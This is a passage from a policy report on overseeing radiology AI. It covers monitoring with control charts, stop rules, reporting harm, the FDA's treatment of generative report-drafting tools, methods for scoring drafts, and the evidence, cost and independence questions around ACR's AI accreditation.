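Tighter limits would catch problems sooner but produce more false alarms. With the three-standard-error rule, a monthly chart gives a false alarm about once in 300 months. A hospital with 12 products on three scanners each would have 36 charts and could expect a false alarm about every nine months, which seems manageable. With a limit of two standard errors, it would have to investigate a false alarm most months.

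A cumulative sum chart can detect small, lasting changes earlier because it carries evidence forward from month to month. For example, the large hospital normally expects five missed bleeds a month. Each month, it could add the number of misses minus seven to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The total would stay near zero in normal months and rise by three in each month with 10 misses. FAMOS used such charts to track the AI's output scores.

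### Problems that monitoring has found

The Mayo Clinic has published one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring so far. Its team has introduced 17 algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images, so the findings may not fully apply to commercial detection software. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024, with daily automated alerts, weekly reviews of trends and a full annual review of each algorithm.

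Two algorithms stopped running entirely. One maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI and normally runs about 29 times a week. Someone had changed the description attached to the images, so they no longer matched the routing rules. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiation treatment and had averaged 32 runs a week. Changes to the technical systems had made its routing impossible, and because an alternative was already in use, the team formally retired it.

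A week with no runs is an obvious sign of a problem for an algorithm that averages 29 runs a week. Another of Mayo's algorithms averages only three, so it would have no runs in about one week in 20 by chance. For software that a facility rarely uses, testing the connection with a sample scan would be better than counting runs.

The team also noticed far more radiologist responses than expected for an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm had been responding to both. Accepted results can enter the patient's record, so the team improved its training materials. In another case, software that outlines arteries in the head and neck often produced no output. Specialists then had to start from scratch, and the median time to finish rose from 19 minutes to 44.

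These problems were broken connections, user mistakes and software failures, not the gradual loss of accuracy that ACR's practice parameter defines as drift. Several of them showed up in simple counts. Drift may be absent partly because it is harder to detect, since a slow fall in sensitivity would take months to show up. Still, a small practice that can do only one kind of monitoring should probably start with counts.

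Published cases of hospitals withdrawing a commercial imaging product after measuring a decline in accuracy seem to be rare. Venugopal and colleagues give an example that may be hypothetical. In their example, a scanner's software was updated in week 6, and in week 7 the AI's outputs differed from the baseline by more than the permitted amount. The hospital paused the triage product in week 8, corrected errors in image preparation, retested the product and put it back into use. The outputs were back to normal by week 10.

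### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, for taking a product offline. ACR recommends that practices decide who has the authority to do this. It suggests three triggers, all concerning children: a significant fall in performance, repeated misrouting of their exams, or an override rate that stays high. It doesn't give numerical thresholds. Misrouting and overrides are likely to reveal a problem first, because few children have any one condition and a fall in performance will usually take longer to detect.

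Adults need stop rules too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that departments specify which events require them to reassess a tool and, if necessary, suspend it. HeadFlag's hospital might adopt these rules:

| Event | Immediate action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A result appears under the wrong patient's name | Turn HeadFlag off | Any radiologist or the IT on-call desk |
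| HeadFlag analyzes two scans of patients under 22 in a month | Block scans from that source | IT on-call desk |
| HeadFlag analyzes less than 90% of a day's eligible scans | Post a notice; emergency department phones about urgent scans | IT on-call desk |
| The vendor installs a new version without notice | Hide the results until the group has tested it | Lead radiologist |
| HeadFlag flags fewer than 124 of the last 150 reported bleeds | Warn all users; review the misses within a week | Lead radiologist |

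The last rule leaves the product on because stopping it could also harm patients. At 80% sensitivity, HeadFlag would still move 24 of the month's 30 bleeds up the queue. Turning it off would leave all 30 patients in the ordinary queue. The choice would be different if physicians had come to rely on the lack of an alert when deciding to send patients home.

Stopping the product only where there is a problem is often better than stopping it everywhere. If the trouble began with an upgrade to scanner 2, the hospital could keep HeadFlag running on scanner 1. The hospital should also practice stopping the product, because the person on call at 3 a.m. may not know how or may need the vendor's help.

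Not everyone who can stop a product needs the power to restart it. If any radiologist can turn HeadFlag off but only the governance group can turn it back on, a mistaken stop might mean a few days without faster readings. The group would need a way to meet at short notice, because staff may hesitate to stop a product if they expect to lose it for a month.

### Reporting harm

ACR recommends that practices use their peer-learning programs, in which radiologists discuss errors to learn from them, to review complications that may involve AI, and that they act on these reviews. Practices should also screen possible safety events to decide which to report as medical device problems, and keep a written procedure for escalating them within the organization.

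Federal rules already require some reports. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a hospital or outpatient diagnostic facility must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Physicians' offices are exempt. Facilities can voluntarily report malfunctions that harmed nobody.

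It can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to harm. Suppose HeadFlag misses a bleed, and the patient gets worse while waiting two hours in the ordinary queue. The radiologist may not see this as a device problem, reasoning that the patient would have waited just as long without HeadFlag. But if the emergency department had stopped phoning about urgent scans because it trusted the software, HeadFlag may well have contributed to the delay. Reviewers need to ask how people were using the product as well as what its output was.

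The Royal College of Radiologists gives broader advice, telling British departments to report near misses as well as injuries, whether or not the vendor is involved. This seems better for AI, since a near miss at one hospital may come from a fault that affects every customer. American practices could do the same voluntarily. In either country, a useful report includes the software version, the AI's output and the times of the scan, the alert and the reading. The practice should save these at once, because the vendor may update the product before anyone investigates.

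### Return to service and retirement

Before restarting a product, the practice should know why it failed and test the correction. Rerunning HeadFlag's 400 original test scans would be little help if an upgrade to scanner 2 caused the failure, because those scans all predate the upgrade. The hospital would need new scans from that scanner and could run HeadFlag silently while collecting them. It should also tell everyone who receives the alerts, including physicians outside radiology, when the product is back in use.

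Some products should be retired permanently. ACR recommends that the governance group define the conditions for retirement, and medical physicists can help write them. Reasons might include a better alternative, as in Mayo's prostate case, a vendor that no longer supports the product, or a staffing change that eliminates the queue the product was meant to shorten. Mayo's yearly reviews include user feedback, which can reveal that radiologists have stopped looking at results even though the software still runs normally. Coombs and colleagues suggest that practices use the registry's data when deciding whether to renew a contract.

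To retire a product, the hospital has to stop sending it scans, cancel the license, close its account and make sure the vendor returns or deletes patients' data as the contract requires. It should keep the test results, minutes and incident records, since a question about a patient's care may come up years later. Staff also need to know the date the alerts will stop, so that nobody takes the absence of an alert to mean that a scan is clear.

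## AI tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices

ACR's practice parameter covers hemorrhage detectors that hospitals build themselves and language models that summarize patients' records. A hospital using either tool may have neither the instructions for use nor the FDA-reviewed performance results that come with a cleared detector.

### Where the FDA draws the line

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. FDA slides list them as administrative support; healthy-lifestyle software; electronic patient records; software that stores, transfers or displays data; and some clinical decision support. Decision support falls outside the definition only if it does not analyze medical images, works from medical information, supports a health professional's decisions, and lets that person check the basis for its recommendations.

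The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is dated January 29, 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the guidance deals with what a tool is for, not how it works. A simple program that measures a tumor on a CT scan can therefore be a device, while a large language model that summarizes the patient's old reports may not be.

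Several of the FDA's examples, reproduced by the National Law Review, pair a function that the agency does not intend to regulate with a similar one that it does.

| Not actively regulated | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings for the report and recommends a diagnosis | Does the same and also analyzes the images |
| Recommends a treatment plan for a patient diagnosed with cognitive impairment | Does the same and also analyzes PET scans |
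| Recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's history | Does the same and also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The FDA's updated guidance covers language models that write a report's impression. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, AI researcher Bill Lotter calls this a change from the 2022 version. He expects little effect on traditional radiology AI, because any product that analyzes images directly is still a device. The American College of Radiology reads the guidance the same way.

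"Not regulated" can be a little misleading. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law on software that gives a single recommendation. It has only chosen not to enforce the rules when one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. For example, if a radiologist describes a small lung nodule for which the guidelines give one follow-up interval, a tool that suggests this interval probably qualifies. A tool that names only one disease when the findings fit three may not.

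Models that hospitals build themselves are harder to classify. A hospital's own hemorrhage detector analyzes images just as a commercial one does, so it performs a function that the FDA regulates. In practice, the FDA has concentrated on companies that sell devices, and hospitals have used their own models on their own patients without FDA review. It is less clear how far the law permits this. A hospital that wanted to sell its detector would need the FDA's permission. ACR's parameter groups locally developed models with unregulated AI.

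### The extra oversight ACR recommends

ACR recommends oversight beyond a practice's usual governance for AI that the FDA does not regulate. It suggests practices may need review by an institutional review board, more resources for monitoring, and extra review by legal, compliance and privacy staff.

An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, would ask whether patients need to give consent and what happens if the software is wrong. Board review suits a tool that the hospital is still studying, but a board might decline to review a language model in routine use because routine use is not research. Board members may also know little about testing software, so the governance group would still have to judge the test results.

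It makes sense for a hospital to monitor its own AI model more closely than a cleared product, because the hospital may be the only one looking for faults. The manufacturer of a cleared product has to investigate complaints and report serious harm to the FDA, so other hospitals may learn about a fault.

A tool that sends text to a commercial language model can also change when the model's developer updates it. In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough to catch such changes (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). A hospital could run a similar test on 50 old sets of findings and have a radiologist review any impression whose meaning changed.

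Lawyers should check that the license allows clinical use, since some developers release models only for research. Privacy staff need to know where the text goes and how long the developer keeps it.

A hospital that builds its own model must also write down the model's intended use, number the versions and record what changed in each, as a manufacturer would. If the data scientist who built the model leaves, the hospital needs either someone else who can repair it or the authority to retire it.

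The parameter does not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk tools. A program that moves dictated sentences into the right part of a template hardly needs the same review as a hospital-built detector, so a practice would have to decide for itself which tools to review most closely.

### Why free text is harder to test

Unlike HeadFlag, the invented hemorrhage detector, a draft report makes many statements, and each can be wrong in several ways.

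| Error | The draft | The scan | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Does not mention a nodule | 9 mm lung nodule | A cancer goes without follow-up |
| Invented finding | Small pleural effusion | No fluid | An unnecessary test |
| Wrong side | Left pneumothorax | Right pneumothorax | A chest tube on the wrong side |
| Wrong severity | Small pneumothorax | Large pneumothorax | Delayed treatment |

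A model can also invent a comparison, such as "unchanged since March" when the patient had no scan in March.

Even if each statement in a draft independently has a 99% chance of being right, about 18% of drafts with 20 statements will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

The same arithmetic applies to the findings a model looks for. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Sham Sokka of the company DeepHealth says that report generation requires high specificity as well as sensitivity. Suppose a model checks each X-ray for 100 findings, with 99% specificity for each. It will produce an average of one false finding per normal X-ray, and about 63% of normal X-rays will have at least one. A specificity of 99.9% would reduce that share to about 10%.

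Testing each finding separately would take a very large number of scans. If a condition appears on one in 500 chest X-rays, a practice would need about 25,000 X-rays to find 50 positive cases. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

The standard for judging an output depends on the tool. A radiologist can check an impression against the dictated findings and a record summary against the record, but must check a draft of the whole report against the images. Omissions are also harder to define in an impression, which is supposed to leave out minor findings, and two good radiologists might disagree about whether it should mention a small cyst.

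A language model's output can vary from run to run, so a practice could also run 50 of its test cases several times and count how often an important finding appears in some outputs but not others.

### Scoring a draft report

The cheapest scores compare the words in a draft with those in a radiologist's report. A simple version is:

word overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the draft + words in the radiologist's report)

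Suppose the radiologist writes: "Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." Two models produce these drafts:

- Draft A: "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal."
- Draft B: "There is a small pneumothorax on the right. The heart is not enlarged. No fluid in the pleural space."

Draft A puts the collapsed lung on the wrong side, but it scores higher than Draft B, which is correct. Draft A has 10 words and shares nine with the radiologist's 10-word report, so it scores 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. Draft B has 19 words and shares only seven with the report, so it scores 14 ÷ 29, or 48%.

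A better method compares findings. One published score, called GREEN, uses a language model to count the findings that match and the clinically significant errors:

score = matching findings ÷ (matching findings + significant errors)

Draft B now scores 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. Draft A has two matching findings and one significant error, so it scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The drafts are now in the right order, but every significant error counts the same. A draft that put the pneumothorax on the correct side but included a small effusion that wasn't there would also score 67%, though it would probably be less dangerous than Draft A.

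A practice should therefore report serious errors separately, by type. For example, two radiologists could independently review 300 drafts, mark each error, and decide whether it could have changed the patient's treatment. If they found no wrong-side errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). A hospital that produces 3,000 drafts a month could have up to about 30 such errors in that time.

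A language model could extend this review to thousands of drafts, but the practice should first compare its marks with the radiologists' on the same 300. A different model from the one that wrote the drafts would be safer, because the original might miss its own mistakes.

Once the tool is in use, the practice can compare each draft with the report the radiologist signs. Frequent changes from "left" to "right" would be a warning sign. Few edits, like a low override rate, could mean that the tool is accurate or that radiologists are missing its errors, so another radiologist should read some of the scans without seeing the drafts.

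### Time saved and errors made

The evidence that drafts save time is stronger than the evidence about their errors. Northwestern Medicine in Illinois built its own model to draft X-ray reports and ran one of the largest studies of such drafts in live use. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Jonathan Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the model's help and the same number reported without it. The average reporting time was 15.5% shorter with the model, at 160 seconds instead of 189. This would save about 49 minutes a day for a radiologist who reports 100 X-rays.

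Reviewers of 800 of the reports found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, but 800 reports are too few to detect a small rise in serious errors. If half came from each group and the drafts doubled the serious error rate from 1% to 2%, the reviewers would expect to find eight serious errors in the reports written with drafts and four in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues also did not assign the X-rays at random, so other differences between the groups could have affected the times.

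Tests outside routine care have found larger reductions in reading time. In a 2025 study in *Radiology*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays without AI drafts and then with them. The average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The radiologists always used the drafts in the second session, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Companies' own figures for efficiency gains vary widely. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% efficiency gain for Cognita's chest X-ray model, based on preliminary data. A company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports a 49% reduction in reporting time from a pilot study (95% interval 43% to 54%).

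Harrison.ai also reported that, on average across 14 important findings, its drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed. If this holds up in independent tests, it could matter more to patients than the time saved. But Harrison.ai did not report in the release how often the drafts invented a finding or left out one that the radiologist had seen, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit those errors would cancel.

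Hong, now at Stanford, has evaluated more than 10 drafting models and told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. They can also still invent findings, though the models differ considerably. This suggests that a practice should check measurements and locations especially carefully.

### Models that draft whole reports from images

When ACR wrote its parameter, it stated that no model producing a complete interpretation of an image was on the market for patient care in the United States. This still appears to be largely true in early December 2026, but it is no longer a full account.

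These models analyze images, so companies need FDA authorization to sell them for patient care, whereas an impression writer may be exempt from FDA regulation. According to Palmer, none of the models had authorization as of June 2026. Harrison.ai's late November release describes its drafting software as investigational.

The FDA has given at least three of them a breakthrough designation: Cognita's in March, Aidoc's in June and Harrison.ai's in November. The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. According to Harrison.ai's release, only 16% of devices with the designation have reached the market.

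A breakthrough designation can also cover only part of what a product does. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a tool that would draft reports covering more than 100 findings. According to Palmer, Aidoc's designation applies to the tool only when it detects and describes four life-threatening findings.

These models already process some patients' X-rays. Palmer reports that Aidoc customers and practices belonging to Radiology Partners, which owns Cognita, were using the models in research approved by institutional review boards. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was preparing to try Aidoc's tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

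Practices can also buy the parts separately. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product, on sale since June, that turns findings from the practice's choice of AI models into a draft report. It works with any vision-language model (one that processes both images and text), including open-source and locally built ones. A practice could connect it to an unauthorized model and get a draft of the whole report without buying a complete drafting system. The model would still be analyzing images, so the practice should get legal advice before using it on patients.

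DeepHealth's Reporting Pro, also launched in June, combines dictation with AI-generated findings and impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). A governance group considering a product like this should ask which part produces the findings and whether the FDA has cleared that part.

The FDA does not object as such to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In September the agency cleared a DeepHealth product built on one (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The product marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, and these marks are much easier to test than a full report.

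### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and asked for comments by October 19. The FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and does not propose any change in policy.

The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Providing background information carries less risk than recommending an action, and acting without supervision carries the most. A radiology practice could use the same two criteria to rank its unregulated tools. A tool that writes impressions only by rephrasing findings would rank as lower risk than one that recommends a biopsy.

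Companies would then test their products somewhat as medical schools test students. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the software recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended role, indicates when it is uncertain and gives consistent answers on repeated runs. Depending on the risk, a company might also have to test the product on past cases, run it on live cases without using its output in care, have clinicians judge its output or conduct a prospective study. Language models could grade some of the results if those models were independent of both the company and the developer of the product's underlying model.

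The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, but it has argued for the idea since 2024 and sells services to companies that would benefit. The case for it is good, since no premarket study could cover every finding a drafting model might report. However, more undiscovered errors would reach patients, and hospitals could have to do much of the monitoring.

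The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices does not settle which generative tools are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal guidance may also be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only after a 2021 action plan. The agency could still authorize a drafting product before issuing guidance, as it did with some of the first predetermined change control plans.

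### What the accreditation announcement leaves open

According to Imaging Technology News, ACR announced that the accreditation will cover "certain" AI applications that the FDA does not regulate as software devices. Suppose HeadFlag's hospital also has a tool that writes report impressions, a kidney-measuring model that its staff built, and a record summarizer that belongs to its IT department. Three of its radiologists are trying a report-drafting model in a study, and a few others use a public chatbot to reword sentences.

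The impression writer and the kidney model are the most likely to count, because the parameter clearly covers generative tools and locally developed models. It is less clear whether the summarizer counts, because radiologists use it but the radiology department does not control it. A review board supervises the drafting model, and it may not count as deployed. The chatbot may not be in the inventory.

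ACR also has not said what evidence it would accept for a tool that writes text. A facility could submit a word-overlap score, a count of serious errors or only the minutes of the meeting that approved the tool. It is also unclear what would happen if a tool's legal status changed while a facility's certificate was valid, for instance if the FDA authorized a drafting model that the facility had been using in research. The pilot may answer some of these questions if at least a few of the 10 sites use such tools.

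## What accreditation would prove, and who would seek it

An AI accreditation certificate could support three claims about a radiology facility, each requiring different evidence: that it has suitable procedures for AI, that its staff follow them, and that its patients do better as a result.

| Evidence | Suitable procedures | Staff follow them | Patients do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, minutes, inventory | Strong | Weak | None |
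| Logs and monitoring data | Some | Strong, if complete | Weak |
| Site visit | Strong | Good for that day | None |
| Outcome data | None | Weak | Strong, with a fair comparison |

Suppose the hospital that uses HeadFlag, the hypothetical hemorrhage detector, requires its IT desk to post a notice whenever the software analyzes less than 90% of a day's eligible scans. The written policy would show that the rule exists. If the log shows a day when the software analyzed only 60% and nobody posted a notice, staff did not follow the rule. On a site visit, a reviewer could ask the person on call what they would do if the figure fell below 90%, though staff would probably have prepared for the question. None of this would show whether patients with bleeds got treatment sooner.

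According to the preamble of ACR's practice parameter, following the guidance will not guarantee an accurate diagnosis or a good outcome.

Proving that accreditation improves patient outcomes would take a very large study. Suppose 4 in every 10,000 head CTs at unaccredited hospitals lead to a harmful delay in diagnosing a bleed, and accreditation cuts this to 3. A study would need about 550,000 scans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten hospitals the size of HeadFlag's, with about 7,300 head CTs a year each, would take seven and a half years to supply one of the groups. A study would detect a difference much sooner if it measured the share of eligible scans that reach the software, or how long patients with bleeds wait for a reading.

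### Whether accreditation has improved care elsewhere

The closest precedent is mammography accreditation. Since October 1994, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 has required US mammography facilities to have accreditation from an FDA-approved body, an FDA certificate and a yearly inspection. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in 1997 that the share of facilities failing an image quality test had fallen from 11% to 2%.

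This is a large improvement, but the law applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group. Facilities were also buying better machines, and many had already joined ACR's voluntary program. Even if the law caused most of the change, it combined accreditation with annual government inspections and the threat of closure, which ACR's AI program lacks.

Radiologists still differed in how well they read the better images. In a 1996 *Archives of Internal Medicine* study, Craig Beam and colleagues had 108 radiologists from 50 accredited mammography centers read the same 79 mammograms. Their sensitivities spanned a range of at least 40 percentage points. Accreditation had covered the equipment and the physicians' qualifications but had not tested how many cancers each physician found. AI accreditation could have the same gap if reviewers check that a facility measures its AI products'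 accuracy but set no minimum for it.

In a randomized trial reported by J. Warren Salmon and colleagues in 2003, half of 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, entered an accreditation program. Their average compliance with the program's standards rose from 38% to 76%, while compliance at the other hospitals went from 37% to 38%. Of the separate quality indicators, only nurses' opinions of the quality of care clearly improved. The trial was small, and better procedures may take longer to affect patients, but it is good evidence that accreditation can change what a hospital does without producing a measurable benefit soon afterwards.

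In a 2018 study in *The BMJ*, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared about 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 US hospitals. Private organizations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had inspected the rest.

| | Accredited | State inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
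| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

The difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the difference in medical deaths did not. The study compares two kinds of outside review, so it provides little evidence about the effect of having none, which is the usual situation for AI. The hospitals also differed in size and location, and adjusting for these differences may not have removed their whole effect.

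Staff may also behave differently when reviewers are present. In a 2017 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michael Barnett and colleagues found that 7.03% of patients admitted to 1,984 US hospitals during unannounced accreditation surveys died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The adjusted difference was only 0.12 percentage points, and the researchers could not tell what staff had done differently. But if the effect is real, care improved during the surveys and then declined again. For AI, this favors logs over interviews, because logs can cover ordinary weeks before staff began preparing for the visit.

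Fewer studies have examined accreditation for imaging other than mammography. In a 2004 study in the *Journal of Vascular Surgery*, O. William Brown and colleagues repeated neck artery ultrasound scans done by unaccredited laboratories and often got a different result. However, they did the repeat scans in their own accredited laboratory, and patients referred for a repeat may have had unusually difficult scans. Better laboratories may also be more likely to apply for accreditation, in which case accreditation would identify good laboratories without having improved them.

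If ACR has more applicants after the pilot than it can review at once, it could avoid that problem by randomly choosing which facilities to review first and comparing them with those still waiting. This would delay some facilities by about a year, but it would produce better evidence than most accreditation programs have.

AI accreditation would probably lead to more complete inventories, more local testing and faster discovery of routing faults. It is much less certain to reduce missed diagnoses.

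### Who has a reason to apply

Federal law requires many facilities to be accredited through one of ACR's older programs or a competitor's. A facility must be accredited to perform mammography legally. Since 2012, physicians' offices and independent imaging centers have also needed accreditation before Medicare will pay them for performing CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans, including PET. The Medicare rule does not apply to hospitals.

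These rules do not cover AI. As of early December 2026, no US insurer, state or federal program appears to require AI accreditation or pay more to facilities that have it. This is unsurprising, since ACR has not yet accredited any facility.

Texas may come closest to offering a legal benefit. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, can protect an organization that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it also substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk. A hospital might argue that ACR's parameter is such a framework. But the law mainly covers intentional misuse of AI, so the defense would rarely matter to a radiology department.

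For now the main external reward is reputation. ACR's lighter recognition program, ARCH-AI, offers a badge meant to show a facility's commitment to patients, payers and referring physicians, according to Applied Radiology's *ACR Launches First Medical Practice AI QA Program*. Few patients are likely to choose a hospital by its AI certificate, and those with emergencies such as strokes have no time to compare hospitals. A hospital choosing between two radiology groups might care more, particularly if its lawyers have asked how each group oversees its software.

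Accreditation can also help radiologists get funding from their own hospital. A chief executive who wants the certificate may agree to pay for someone to maintain the AI inventory after radiologists have spent years asking for one.

The first applicants will probably be large health systems that already have an AI committee, because they have the least left to do to qualify. Their applications would help ACR test its process, but accredited facilities would then look better than others even if accreditation had changed nothing.

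Insurance coverage could eventually change who applies for accreditation. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has announced an AI Economics Committee to work on Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance coverage of radiology AI. If insurers begin to pay for more AI, they may want assurance that facilities use it properly, and requiring accreditation would be a convenient way to get it. Medicare did this with CT and MRI. A similar rule for AI is speculation, since ACR does not appear to have proposed one.

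### How Japan pays for AI management

Japan already links payment to the management of imaging AI. Its public health insurance pays hospitals an extra fee for having specialists manage their imaging. In 2022 the government raised the top fee from 300 to 340 points and added the safe management of diagnostic AI to the conditions, according to Yoshiyuki Watanabe (2024) of Shiga University of Medical Science. A hospital must follow the Japan Radiological Society's guideline and put a full-time physician who specializes in imaging in charge.

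Each point is worth 10 yen, so the increase was 400 yen, or roughly $3. A hospital that claimed the fee 2,000 times a month would receive an extra 800,000 yen, which could pay for some of a radiologist's time. Besides AI management, the Japanese health ministry's fee criteria (2022) require the hospital's imaging specialists to report at least 80% of CT and nuclear medicine exams by the next working day, so the higher fee is not payment for managing AI alone.

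Hospital size also matters. The Asia Business Daily's *VUNO's 'Chest CT Interpretation Assistance Solution' to Receive Insurance Coverage in Japan* reports that a hospital needs six full-time radiology specialists, among other conditions, to qualify. According to Watanabe, the government added a tier in 2024 for hospitals with an emergency center and at least three such specialists. A small hospital with one radiologist still gets nothing extra for managing its AI, although it may find the work hardest.

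Insurance payment seems to have encouraged the profession to write rules. The Korean AI company Lunit told AuntMinnie that the society published its guideline and a list of eligible products because insurance payment had been approved for a chest X-ray product based on Lunit's software. A US insurer that wanted to do the same could cite ACR's parameter, but would have to decide whether to accept a facility's own statement of compliance or require accreditation.

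### Cost, and facilities that may be left out

Staff time will probably cost more than the accreditation fee, which ACR has yet to announce. If a practice ran three local tests, each taking 40 hours of radiologist time at $250 an hour, the reading alone would cost $30,000.

Much of this cost does not depend on a facility's size. Suppose a small practice spends $50,000 preparing for accreditation and keeping it for three years, while a large health system spends $150,000. If the practice performs 20,000 exams a year and the system performs 500,000, the practice pays about 83 cents per exam and the system pays 10 cents. Neither would be ruined by the expense, but the small practice would pay about eight times as much per exam for a certificate that brings in no extra money.

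ACR may be able to lower the cost for facilities that already use its other programs. Its chief executive, Dana Smetherman, told Radiology Business that ACR had built its AI registry on "the backbone of the infrastructure" of its existing accreditation programs. A rural hospital that has already sent ACR its CT records should not have to enter the same staff and scanner details again. ACR could also let several practices submit one shared test of the same product if each showed that its own scans reached the software.

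The mammography law is a somewhat reassuring precedent, because the General Accounting Office found that it had not greatly reduced access to mammograms, even though some facilities closed. But women and physicians already expected hospitals to offer mammography, so most facilities had a strong reason to meet the standards. A four-radiologist practice with one hemorrhage detector could turn it off rather than seek accreditation.

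That could be good or bad for patients, depending on the product. If nobody at the practice has time to check that the detector receives the right scans, turning it off may be safer. If the detector works well and the practice has a long queue at night, patients could lose a benefit because of paperwork. While the program remains voluntary, the practice can keep the detector and go without accreditation. The risk to small practices would be much greater if insurers required accreditation for payment.

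### How independent ACR is

ACR calls the program an "independent framework", and ACR's Tessa Cook describes it as an "independent way to demonstrate" a facility's commitment, according to Imaging Technology News. Her colleague Christoph Wald had earlier told TechTarget that ACR was an "independent convener".

ACR is independent of the facility under review and of the AI vendor. That independence matters because a hospital has a reason to be lenient when it judges its own software. But ACR is not independent of radiologists, who make up much of its membership, or of the standard, which it helped write.

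Several people have also had roles at more than one stage. Cook led the writing of the parameter and now speaks for the accreditation. Ben Wandtke, who chairs the Commission on Quality and Safety, was also on the writing committee. Wald and David Larson co-wrote the 2025 plan for accreditation and then sat on the committee that resolved comments on the parameter. Some overlap is hard to avoid because relatively few people know both radiology and AI well, but it means that a reviewer who thinks a requirement is pointless may have to tell the people who wrote it.

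ACR also sells a service that helps facilities meet its recommendations. Under ACR's parameter, practices should submit data to qualified registries or compare their AI's performance against them. The parameter's only example is Assess-AI, ACR's own registry. When ACR launched ARCH-AI in 2024, it said Assess-AI could help practices meet the program's standards. At a London conference in June 2026, ACR presented the guideline, the quality program and its "growing suite of tools" together as help for medical facilities worldwide.

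A registry works better when more facilities join, so ACR has good clinical reasons to promote it. But an accreditor that collects a fee from each registry participant also has a financial reason to require participation. ACR could address this conflict fairly easily by accepting any monitoring system that measures the same things. It has not announced whether it will.

A less obvious conflict of interest concerns who may use AI. The parameter limits use to licensed physicians. This is a reasonable safeguard, since a person who cannot read a head CT will struggle to notice a missed bleed, but it also protects radiologists' jobs. If future software became safe enough for a nurse practitioner to use alone in a rural clinic, ACR would have relevant expertise but also a financial reason to oppose the change.

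An accreditor that collects fees from the organizations it judges may hesitate to fail them. In 2017 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, had rarely withdrawn accreditation from hospitals where government inspectors found serious safety violations. Losing accreditation can close a hospital, so giving the hospital time to fix the problems is often sensible. The public could learn of these violations only because government inspectors had visited separately. The FDA similarly oversees ACR's mammography accreditation, but no outside body appears to oversee its AI accreditation.

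### The case for letting the profession do it

Radiologists have knowledge that an outside inspector would find hard to acquire. A lawyer or a government auditor can see that a hospital recorded seven missed bleeds, but a radiologist can judge from the scans whether a reasonable reader would have caught them. Radiologists may also accept criticism more readily from another radiologist.

Professions can also act before legislators do. ACR was already accrediting facilities when Congress passed its mammography law, so the government could build on a working program. ACR may be able to act first again with AI. It can revise a parameter in a year or two, while formal rules often take much longer.

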